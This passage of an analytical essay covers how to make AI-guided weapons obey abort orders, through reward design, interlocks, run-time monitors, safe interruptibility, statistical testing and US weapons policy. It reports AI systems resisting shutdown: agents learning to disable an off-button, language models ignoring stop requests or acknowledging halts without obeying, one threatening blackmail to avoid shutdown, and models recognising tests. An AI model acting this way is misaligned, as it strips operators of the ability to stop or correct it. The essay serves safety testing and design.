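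Xu wrote about language models, but this part of the analysis applies to Markov decision processes in general. It is especially relevant to a strict ranking, which depends on deciding correctly whether actions tie on compliance. In the example of the three routes, an error of 0.0002 percentage points per step in the compliance score could shift the estimates by up to 0.02 percentage points, the whole difference between the ridge and the coast. A tolerance does not remove this problem, because a tiny change can still push a route's estimated risk from just inside the tolerance to just outside it, and the weapon then takes a different route.

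Xu proves that a bonus for randomness makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, but that bonus also leaves some chance that a weapon will ignore an abort.

### Situations that training did not include

None of the results above measures whether a priority learned under one set of conditions holds under another. Yang and colleagues tested their policies from new random starting conditions, but only on the tasks used in training. A weapon may receive a recall when its wing is damaged, the weather is unfamiliar or the mission is worth far more than any in training. Its network will still produce an output based on whatever patterns fitted the training flights.

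How the priority can fail depends on how the developer trained the policy. If the developer used a fixed penalty or a multiplier, the weapon carries only the finished policy. It does not compare obeying an abort with completing the mission during flight, so there is no ranking to inspect if the policy responds badly to an unusual target value.

The Q-learning version from Skalse and colleagues instead gives the weapon separate estimates for compliance and for the mission, and the software applies the ranking to them at every decision. A very high mission estimate cannot outweigh a compliance estimate that is clearly worse. The designer can also leave the target's value out of the inputs to the compliance estimate. This removes no information the estimate needs, because under a strict ranking the best achievable compliance does not depend on what the mission is worth. A target worth a million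 then cannot change which actions pass the compliance test.

This protects the ranking against new mission values, but the compliance estimate may still be wrong. If training never included a recall with a damaged wing, the network may estimate that flying on complies with the abort as well as turning back does. Both actions then pass the test, and the policy chooses between them by mission reward.

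## Enforcing the abort outside the learned policy

A priority learned in training can fail in situations that training didn't cover. A designer can guard against this by placing a separate mechanism between the policy and the weapon's controls. The policy may still choose "continue" after an abort, but the mechanism blocks the command. The mechanism doesn't take the mission value M as an input, so it blocks the command whether the target is worth ten points or a million.

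Suppose the mechanism fails on one abort in 10,000. Even if the policy ignores every abort, the weapon disobeys one in 10,000, whatever its missions are worth. If the policy obeys 99 per cent of aborts by itself, and the policy and mechanism fail independently, the weapon disobeys one in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both depend on a radio receiver that misses one abort in 1,000, the weapon disobeys at least one in 1,000.

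### One small module instead of a correct reward

Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that stopping an AI system should not depend on getting its reward right. In his example, a human advises a system on one important decision. A safe choice earns the human 1 point. A gamble either earns 2 points or loses 50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which it will be. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the loss as a gain and always gambles. As a result, the human loses 50 points in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 points on average. Even if every other case earned 2 points, the overall average would be −0.6.

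An off-switch that the system can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty reward still favours the gamble. Carey then hard-codes the system to stop when told. The human recommends the safe choice and orders a shutdown if the system gambles anyway. Working systems earn 1 point and faulty ones earn 0. The average is 0.9, and no one has to find the error first.

People need a shutdown button most when every other assurance has failed, so the button should not depend on those assurances. Carey therefore wants a module small and simple enough to verify rigorously, and able to override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and must have some small incentive to keep it.

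The last two conditions depend on the reward. When Carey let the faulty system reach the gamble by a route where nobody could stop it, the average became negative again. He thinks a design that meets all three conditions is feasible but does not supply one. For a weapon, the verified part would also have to include the receiver, the check that an abort is genuine and the cut-off, so it may be larger than the word "module" suggests.

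### Four ways to stop the weapon

| Mechanism | What stops the weapon | What must work | Effect of a lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | A valid abort | Receiver, authentication, cut-off | Aborts cannot arrive |
| Lapsing permission | No valid renewal for a set time | Regular link, authentication, clock, cut-off | The weapon stops |
| Timed self-deactivation | The end of a set period | Clock, cut-off | None |
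| Runtime monitor | A command that would break a stated limit | Sensors, model of the weapon's motion, backup manoeuvre | None, unless the limit depends on a message |

An interlock disables the engagement function, the part of the weapon that carries out the attack. The abort must reach the interlock without passing through the policy, and the policy must be unable to switch the function back on. Disabling the function does not bring the weapon to its safe state, because a disarmed weapon that keeps flying towards a crowd can still kill people when it lands. Most designs therefore also need a simple backup controller to fly it somewhere safe.

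With lapsing permission, the weapon may attack only while it keeps receiving renewals from its operator. This reverses the earlier incentive to block the radio link, because a weapon that blocks its own renewals can no longer earn the mission reward. The policy could still gain by leading the operator to renew permission that they would have let lapse if they had better information.

The designer must choose how many missed renewals to tolerate. Suppose the operator's station sends one every second and 10 per cent are lost at random. If permission lapses after three misses in a row, about 42 per cent of ten-minute flights lose it by accident. If it lapses after six, only about 0.05 per cent do, but an operator who stops sending renewals may wait six seconds for the weapon to respond. A weapon that needs another six seconds to turn away then cannot be recalled during the last 12 seconds of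 its approach. An explicit abort avoids the wait, so it makes sense to have both, with the lapse as a backup.

A forged renewal is more dangerous than a forged abort, because it keeps a weapon attacking after its operator has tried to stop it. The module should authenticate both kinds of message, but renewals need the stricter check.

Timed self-deactivation works without a communications link, but nobody can use it to recall the weapon before the time runs out. A timer can also encourage attacks that will probably fail. With a minute left, an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success has a higher expected reward than letting the time run out, unless the reward function subtracts enough for failure.

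### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The fourth mechanism is run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that watches the state of the system and the commands of its main controller. When a command would be unsafe, the monitor changes it or hands over to a backup controller. The guarantee is the same whether the main controller is a person or a neural network. It also holds when engineers change the main controller, so a team could retrain a weapon's policy for more valuable targets without repeating the safety proof. Reinforcement learning researchers often call a monitor that works this way during training a shield. A policy trained behind a shield may never experience the forbidden actions, so it may not have learned to avoid them without the shield.

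The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for more than a decade. It compares a fighter's path with a stored terrain map and takes over at the last moment to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground and without any response from the unconscious pilot.

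The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. AFRL credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 and 13. These counts come from the developers and cover only successes, so they don't show how often the system failed to act or acted when it shouldn't have. They are still good evidence that a mechanism outside the main controller can work in service.

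A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions is a less encouraging precedent. It passed flight tests in 2017, but before further tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that it could not enter service without a faster, encrypted data link between aircraft. Auto GCAS needs satellite navigation and a map, but it does not need to receive messages. An abort interlock does, so it is more like the mid-air system.

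A pilot normally has no wish to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS also provides little evidence about a main controller that gains by breaking the limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a closer case on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents have also flown. Their system mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. However, the test covered few scenarios, and the commands came from human pilots, not a learned policy.

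### Why a recall is harder to enforce than an altitude limit

A monitor has to act before the system becomes irrecoverable, like the earlier car that was going too fast to stop. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall. If its greatest deceleration is a and its distance from the wall is d, it can stop only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad

The monitor must brake before the car exceeds this speed.

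The wall is there from the start, as the ground is for Auto GCAS, so the monitor can calculate the last safe moment in advance, but an abort creates a new limit without warning. As with penalties for late aborts, a monitor that kept every possible abort achievable would produce a weapon that never attacks. A monitor can still enforce the separate limit on how long the weapon can be beyond recall, by blocking any approach that would exceed it. Once a timely abort arrives, the monitor can also enforce a boundary around the target, similar to the position limits that Singletary and colleagues tested.

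The guarantee depends on the model of the weapon's motion, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant difference between the model and the real system invalidates it. They also warn that predictions of a recovery path become more sensitive to errors as the path gets longer. This favours a safe state that the weapon can reach quickly. A nearby holding circle, which they suggest as a backup for fixed-wing aircraft, is easier to verify than a long flight home. They caution that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

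Most existing work does not deal with commands such as a recall. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems focus on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions or staying on the road. The paper takes up the separate problem of whether a car's manoeuvres are compatible with its wider instructions.

Obeying aborts and remaining easy to recall can also require different behaviour. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, study how to compute a policy that provably meets a requirement when the designer knows every transition probability. Limiting the chance of reaching bad states is fairly easy. It is harder to require that the system also stay in states from which the risk is acceptable. In one example, the safest policy avoids the bad state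 with probability 3/4, but has only a 1/2 chance of staying in states where the probability of avoiding it is at least 7/12. Another policy has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the bad state and a 2/3 chance of staying in such states. A designer who wants a weapon to stay recallable throughout its flight must therefore state that requirement separately.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

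A weapon that loses permission to attack also needs a rule for getting it back. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. It loses its data link, its navigation becomes unreliable, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. If the link then returns for a moment and one good reading restores full permission, the weapon can attack while most of its information is still bad.

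Suppose renewals are sent every second, permission lapses after three are missed, and a poor link delivers only one every five seconds. If each delivery restores permission at once, the weapon has permission to attack for three of every five seconds. If the software requires ten renewals in a row, the weapon never regains permission on that link.

Oktenli proposes a process whose numbers would be set separately for each type of weapon. The designer first lists the evidence that each action requires, such as a reliable position for navigating or a confirmed identity for attacking. If a mandatory item fails, the weapon immediately loses permission for that action. It regains permission only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed the evidence, or an operator has given fresh approval. A restored permission also lapses if the evidence behind it changes before the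 weapon acts. Finally, testers try to make the weapon regain permission too early.

One objection is that an enemy could protect an area by jamming it continuously. Oktenli replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It could still navigate, observe or return to a chosen area, and it could keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. Letting it attack without a link weakens abort compliance, because it could not receive a recall during the attack.

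The article is one researcher's proposal and reports no tests. The slow recovery it proposes suits permissions lost because of poor evidence, but after a genuine abort, even perfect evidence should not restore permission. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup stays in control until a specified release condition is met. For a recall, that condition should be a new order from an authorised person.

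### What the policy can still gain

None of these mechanisms changes the mission's value to the policy. An interlock that enforces every abort makes preventing aborts more rewarding, as does a penalty large enough to make the policy obey. On the earlier mission worth 1,000 points, the gain from preventing aborts rises from 20 points to 160. At the moment of the attack, the interlock works equally well for any mission value, but the incentive to avoid triggering it grows with that value. A policy can learn to act on this incentive only if its training simulator includes the interlock and some way of avoiding it.

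*Safe interruptibility* is meant to remove this incentive from the learning process. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines it, roughly, as learning in the long run to behave as if there would be no further interruptions. In the paper's example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, people shut it down and carry it inside, so it may learn to stay indoors even though nobody intended to change its job.

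Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a forced change to the agent's actions. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, even if the interruption forced a different one, while a related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that was taken. Suppose a weapon's approach is worth 80 points if uninterrupted, but half the time an interlock forces the weapon back, where it earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning still values the approach at 80, while Sarsa values it at 40 and would switch to an uninterrupted alternative worth 50. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action its own policy would have chosen.

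The conditions require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so early in training some interruptions must fail to take effect. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a weapon that learns in the field. The result for Q-learning also assumes a finite set of states and holds only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. They also say that scheduled interruptions, which would include a self-deactivation timer, may need a completely different solution because the agent should prepare for them.

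An agent that plans perfectly and takes interruptions into account is not safely interruptible in general. In one counterexample, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the first of two courses of action is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. Interruptions occur only on the first course. If they take effect at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less, so the agent does best by choosing the second course and avoiding interruption.

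### Adding the interlock after training

For a frozen policy, a simpler option, which Orseau and Armstrong also mention, is to train the policy without interruptions and add the interruption mechanism afterwards. Riedl and Harrison (2017) tested this in *Enter the Matrix* with a Q-learning agent on a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the goal, and the agent could disable the button.

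| Interruptions | Did the agent disable the button? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |
| During training, with the virtual world | No | 9,967 |

When the agent was interrupted only after training, it lost over 4,000 points but never disabled the button, because it had never learned that doing so would help. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors would not be enough because, as Riedl and Harrison point out, an agent could learn by trial and error that locking a door makes trials last longer, without detecting the button behind it.

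Their own remedy is for agents that keep learning while in use. Pressing the button halts the physical robot and connects its software to a simulation in which the task continues, so the agent loses no reward from the interruption. After release, a frozen copy of the policy steers the robot back to work while the original continues in the simulation. When they left out this last step and slightly changed the layout and rewards, the agent disabled the button every time. They have no formal proof that the full method always works and offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

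A weapon's policy trained without aborts learns no reason to avoid the interlock, but it also learns no response to a recall, so stopping the weapon depends entirely on the interlock. A policy trained to obey aborts provides a second layer of protection, but it may also have learned that avoiding them earns more reward. The random aborts described earlier, which the simulator delivers regardless of what the weapon has done to its radio or operator, could teach obedience without rewarding attempts to block them. The developer could then add the interlock before flight. The policy could still choose an approach on which most aborts come too late, so the runtime monitor would have to enforce the limit on time beyond recall.

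## Testing a claim that the weapon will always obey

After a developer trains a policy to obey aborts or fits an interlock, someone has to test the claim that the finished weapon always obeys. A single failure would disprove it. However many tests the weapon passes, the results cannot prove the claim, because they only put an upper limit on how often the weapon might disobey in conditions like those tested.

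### What a clean record can show

Suppose a weapon has a fixed probability p of ignoring a valid abort that arrives in time, and testers send it n such aborts. If the trials are independent, the chance that it obeys every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.1 per cent. A weapon that ignores one abort in 1,000 would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a violation, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. A single violation in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

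A developer can't get around this by retraining after each failed test and reporting only the one that passed. If 14 successive versions each ignore one abort in 1,000 on average, there is about a 51 per cent chance that at least one of them will obey every abort in a test of 3,000 trials.

In this formula, n is the number of aborts, not flights. If commanders abort one flight in 1,000, it would take about three million ordinary flights to collect 3,000 aborts, so testers have to order aborts deliberately. Live tests can supply only a few. If a real aircraft is recalled twenty times and obeys every time, the upper bound on its rate of disobedience is still about 14 per cent. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, and any error in the simulator affects the result.

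Trials are also less independent than they look. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of software tasks and gave each of seven language models 3,000 requests in real developers' sessions. They recorded no violations by four of the models. If the 3,000 trials were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate for each of those four would be 0.1 per cent. But the requests were spread over only 50 sessions, with 60 in each. If a model responded the same way to all 60 requests in a session, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be about 6 per cent. Sending a weapon 3,000 aborts in 50 simulated scenarios would have the same weakness.

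Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their intervals. That method fails when a model has no violations, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. For one set of 300 requests, it gives the model Grok 4.6 an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, although even 300 independent trials without a violation could not rule out a violation rate just under 1 per cent.

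### Tests that stay below the break-even value

In the earlier example, ignoring an abort scores higher than obeying it on any mission worth more than 125. Suppose testers send 3,000 aborts on missions worth up to 100. The optimal policy obeys them all, and the testers correctly conclude that disobedience is rare on such missions. On a mission worth 200, the same policy ignores every abort. More tests on missions worth up to 100 would tighten the bound on the disobedience rate for those missions without revealing that the policy disobeys on more valuable ones.

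Even a test on missions chosen at random from those the weapon will really fly can miss the rare ones where it would disobey. If one mission in 10,000 is worth more than 125, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The bound of 0.1 per cent would still be correct as an average, since the true rate of disobedience over all missions is 0.01 per cent. But a commander who tried to recall the weapon from one of the valuable missions would fail every time.

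### A test plan that varies the stakes

Testers therefore have to look for the conditions in which disobedience would pay.

| What to vary | Range to cover | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mission value | From the lowest value in training to well above the highest that planners could enter, including several targets at once | The policy obeys only below a break-even value |
| Abort timing | From launch to the last moment when the weapon can still obey, including during turns and after damage | Training never covered an abort at that point |
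| Detection | Situations in which the training program was likely to miss a violation | The policy disobeys where it was rarely penalised |
| Link quality | Clear, weak, intermittent and jammed links, with genuine and forged messages | Doubt about an abort makes the policy more likely to ignore it |
| Time to completion | Many and few steps left before the mission reward | Discounting makes late aborts more profitable to ignore |

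Tests have to vary the mission's value and the timing of the abort together. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an immediate penalty of 100, the best policy on a mission worth 200 ignores aborts that arrive in the last 46 steps. On a mission worth 130, it ignores them only in the last three steps, and on a mission worth 100 it obeys them all. Testers who tried only early aborts on high-value missions and late aborts only on low-value ones would see perfect obedience.

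For a frozen policy, "detection" means detection during training. Suppose the training program caught every ignored abort in clear weather but only half of them in cloud, and the policy can tell the difference. The break-even value is 125 in clear weather and 62.5 in cloud. On a mission worth 100, the weapon would obey an abort in clear weather and ignore it in cloud. The testers need their own way to score violations, since the training program would again miss half of the ignored aborts in cloud.

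Five factors with five settings each make 3,125 combinations. Sending 3,000 aborts in each would take more than nine million trials, which is possible only in a fast simulator. Testers need fewer trials if they search for the setting at which the weapon stops obeying. If it obeys when a factor is set to 100 and disobeys at 200, they can try 150 and keep halving the gap, which will locate the switch to within one point in seven steps. They should try a range of widely spaced values first, because a neural network might disobey at one value and obey again at a higher one.

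The plan also needs control flights in which nobody sends an abort. Otherwise, a weapon that turns back for some other reason will look obedient. Munirathinam (2026) used this kind of control in a study of software agents, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, and caught a scoring error. The scoring rule recorded that an agent had acknowledged a stop request when nobody had sent one, because a keyword matched part of the test account's name.

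For weapons that can lose and regain permission to attack, Oktenli's Modern War Institute article recommends plotting that permission throughout a jamming attack. Short bursts of jamming might switch the permission on and off, and a test that recorded only the final outcome could miss this. He also wants testers to check whether permission granted under one version of the software remains in effect after a change to another version.

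### Telling a trade-off from a strict priority

The clearest sign of a finite trade-off is that the weapon switches from obeying the abort to ignoring it as the mission value rises, and that the switch point moves as the break-even formula predicts. With P = 100, q = 1 and A = 0, the formula puts the switch at a mission value of 100/s. If testers make the target harder to hit, so that s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the switch should move from 125 to 250. This shift would be unlikely if the network were just responding badly to unfamiliar values.

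Testers may be able to find the trade-off without seeing a single violation. If the policy estimates a value for each action, and the estimates are accurate, the value of obeying exceeds the value of ignoring by

100 − 0.8M

The difference is 60 points on a mission worth 50 and 20 points on one worth 100. The weapon passes both tests, but a straight line through the two results reaches zero for a mission worth 125. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing of autonomous systems, lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods. This broadly means recording data from inside the software's decision process as well as the weapon's actions.

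Some policies produce only a probability for each action, but testers can use those probabilities as a similar warning. With the earlier randomness bonus of 5, the chance of ignoring an abort rises from about 0.07 per cent on a mission worth 80 to 1.8 per cent at 100 and 8 per cent at 110. Developers often make the final policy always take its most probable action, which hides this pattern, so testers need access to the probabilities.

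If a weapon disobeys at every mission value, its receiver may be missing aborts, or training may have failed to teach it to obey them. The penalty may also be proportional to the mission value but too small. In the earlier example of such a penalty, ignoring an abort earns more expected reward than obeying only while s is above 0.6. If disobedience stops when testers make the target hard enough to bring s below 0.6, the penalty is the likely cause.

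If the weapon obeys at every mission value tested, the result is consistent with a strict priority on obeying but does not prove one. A finite penalty of 800,000 would give the same result on every mission worth less than a million. An assessor has to examine the design to tell a strict priority from a large penalty. If the software caps the mission value at 200 before the policy receives it, tests up to 200 cover every value the policy can receive. If the software ranks actions by a compliance estimate that does not use the mission value, the tests have to check whether that estimate is right, which still requires varying everything else in the plan.

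### Shutdown experiments on language models

The closest public experiments test language-model agents, which carry out computer tasks by writing commands. Thorstad describes the best known, from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

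OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Telling it that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2 per cent, so stating a strict priority in words greatly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

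Critics think the models were mostly confused by unclear instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told three models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the original study used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the remaining problem lay with one model out of thirteen. He is asking whether the study supports fears of an existential catastrophe, but for someone who needs a recall to work, a model that carries on because it misunderstood the order has still failed.

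Biyani and colleagues ran a broader test, with 63,000 requests in six different wordings, each placed at ten points in a task. Their results support varying the conditions instead of relying on an average:

- Across the seven models, violations in developers' sessions ranged from 0.3 per cent when the request said that the task had been cancelled to 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored or refused 18.2 per cent of the plain orders.
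- On one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start to 6.1 per cent near the end. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent.
- GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings.

In most of the violations on those two sets of tasks, the models issued another command without an open refusal or a request for delay. A monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed these violations.

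An agent can also acknowledge an order without obeying it. Munirathinam asked agents to check the health of a server and sent a halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both old models by 2026, carried on in all 40 trials. They acknowledged all 20 halts that arrived as messages in the conversation, but none of the 20 that arrived in a command's output. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80 per cent of the time. The samples are small, but the results suggest a weapon test should record separately whether the abort arrived, whether the software recognised it and whether the weapon obeyed.

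Munirathinam also tested a software interlock, a separate program that ended the run as soon as it detected the halt. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas agents that had to stop themselves did so in 23 per cent of runs. The program works the same way whatever the model does, so this result mainly confirms that its code was correct. If we didn't know how the program worked, 120 runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on its failure rate.

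### Why these results are only indirect evidence

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a reward penalty. The researchers changed the instructions given to models that were already trained, and nobody knows what values for M, P or q, if any, would describe that training. To isolate the penalty, a researcher could train several copies of one simulated policy, changing only P. With penalties of 50, 100 and 200, the formula predicts switches at 62.5, 125 and 250.

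Language models also respond to the wording of a request and the scenario around it. A weapon policy might receive an abort as a single number, which is harder to misunderstand, but then nobody can fix a bad response by explaining the order more clearly.

Some models may recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two sets of benchmark tasks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. A weapon policy could behave differently in tests and in use without understanding what a test is. If every simulated abort in training happened under clear skies, the policy may have learned a response that depends on clear skies.

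The tests also start after a request has arrived, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never making one. In a separate experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A test plan for a weapon therefore has to measure how often valid aborts are not sent or do not arrive, and whether the weapon's own actions contributed.

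### What American weapons policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The tests and related measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version said "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also closer to what testing can deliver. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, how many trials are needed, or what failure rate is acceptable, although it directs a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

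It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This leaves unclear whether a strike after a recall counts, because the commander did intend to hit the target at launch. A test plan should state that such a strike counts.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. It defines this supervision as the ability to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The exemption therefore depends on a working abort, so evidence that these weapons obey an abort is especially important.

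The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) gives more detailed procedures for operational testing of AI. It calls for a set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in training, and for records of when and how often a model is retrained. But it explicitly excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. A weapon policy trained that way still has to meet the directive's general requirements. A tester could still borrow the manual's methods, and a hidden set of abort scenarios at high mission values would be a good start.

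The policy is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, reports that, under revised targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the same report, a Pentagon official insists that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Spanish version, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so anyone relying on the 2023 directive would need to check whether a later version has replaced it.

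### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding.

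Neither Article 36 nor the directive prescribes a test for aborts, and a weapon that cannot be recalled, such as an artillery shell, is not unlawful for that reason alone. But the reviewer needs to know when a recall will work, because a commander may rely on it to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. If testers have shown obedience only on missions worth up to 100, the reviewer could recommend approving the weapon only for those missions.

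The directive also requires a legal review when the department modifies a weapon, and a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. A planner who raises one target's value from 100 to 200 does not change the software and might regard this as routine data entry, even though it takes the mission past the break-even value. The approval should therefore specify the highest permitted mission value and require new tests for any increase.

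### Weapons that keep learning

After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires further testing of any changes to check that they have not weakened "critical safety features". If the developer lists abort compliance as one of these features, it has to repeat the abort tests on every retrained policy. The Department of Defense manual notes that training runs on the same data can produce different models, so 3,000 clean trials of one version do not count towards the next. Developers can repeat a fixed set of scenarios to catch new faults quickly, but they also need new scenarios, because a policy adjusted until it passes the fixed set may still fail in others.

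Retesting is harder if a weapon learns in service. In her Homeland Security Newswire commentary, Areej argues that certification applies to a system at one point in time and means less as the system keeps learning. An enemy could also feed it misleading data through camouflage, deception or electronic warfare. She notes that the drones in the two Ukrainian incidents were not adapting to battlefield data, so this is a concern about future weapons.

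A weapon that keeps learning in service could unlearn its obedience to aborts. A simulator has a record of each valid abort, so it can penalise the weapon for ignoring one. In service, the weapon's software might reward each successful strike it detects, while nothing on board detects violations. The detection rate q is then zero, so further learning favours ignoring aborts, however large the original penalty was. Even if the software does detect violations, the weapon may fly 1,000 missions for each abort it receives, and updates that improve its performance on those missions could weaken its response to the abort.

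A developer can avoid much of this by letting the weapon record data in flight but learn only on the ground. Testers can then repeat the abort tests on each new policy before anyone installs it, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.
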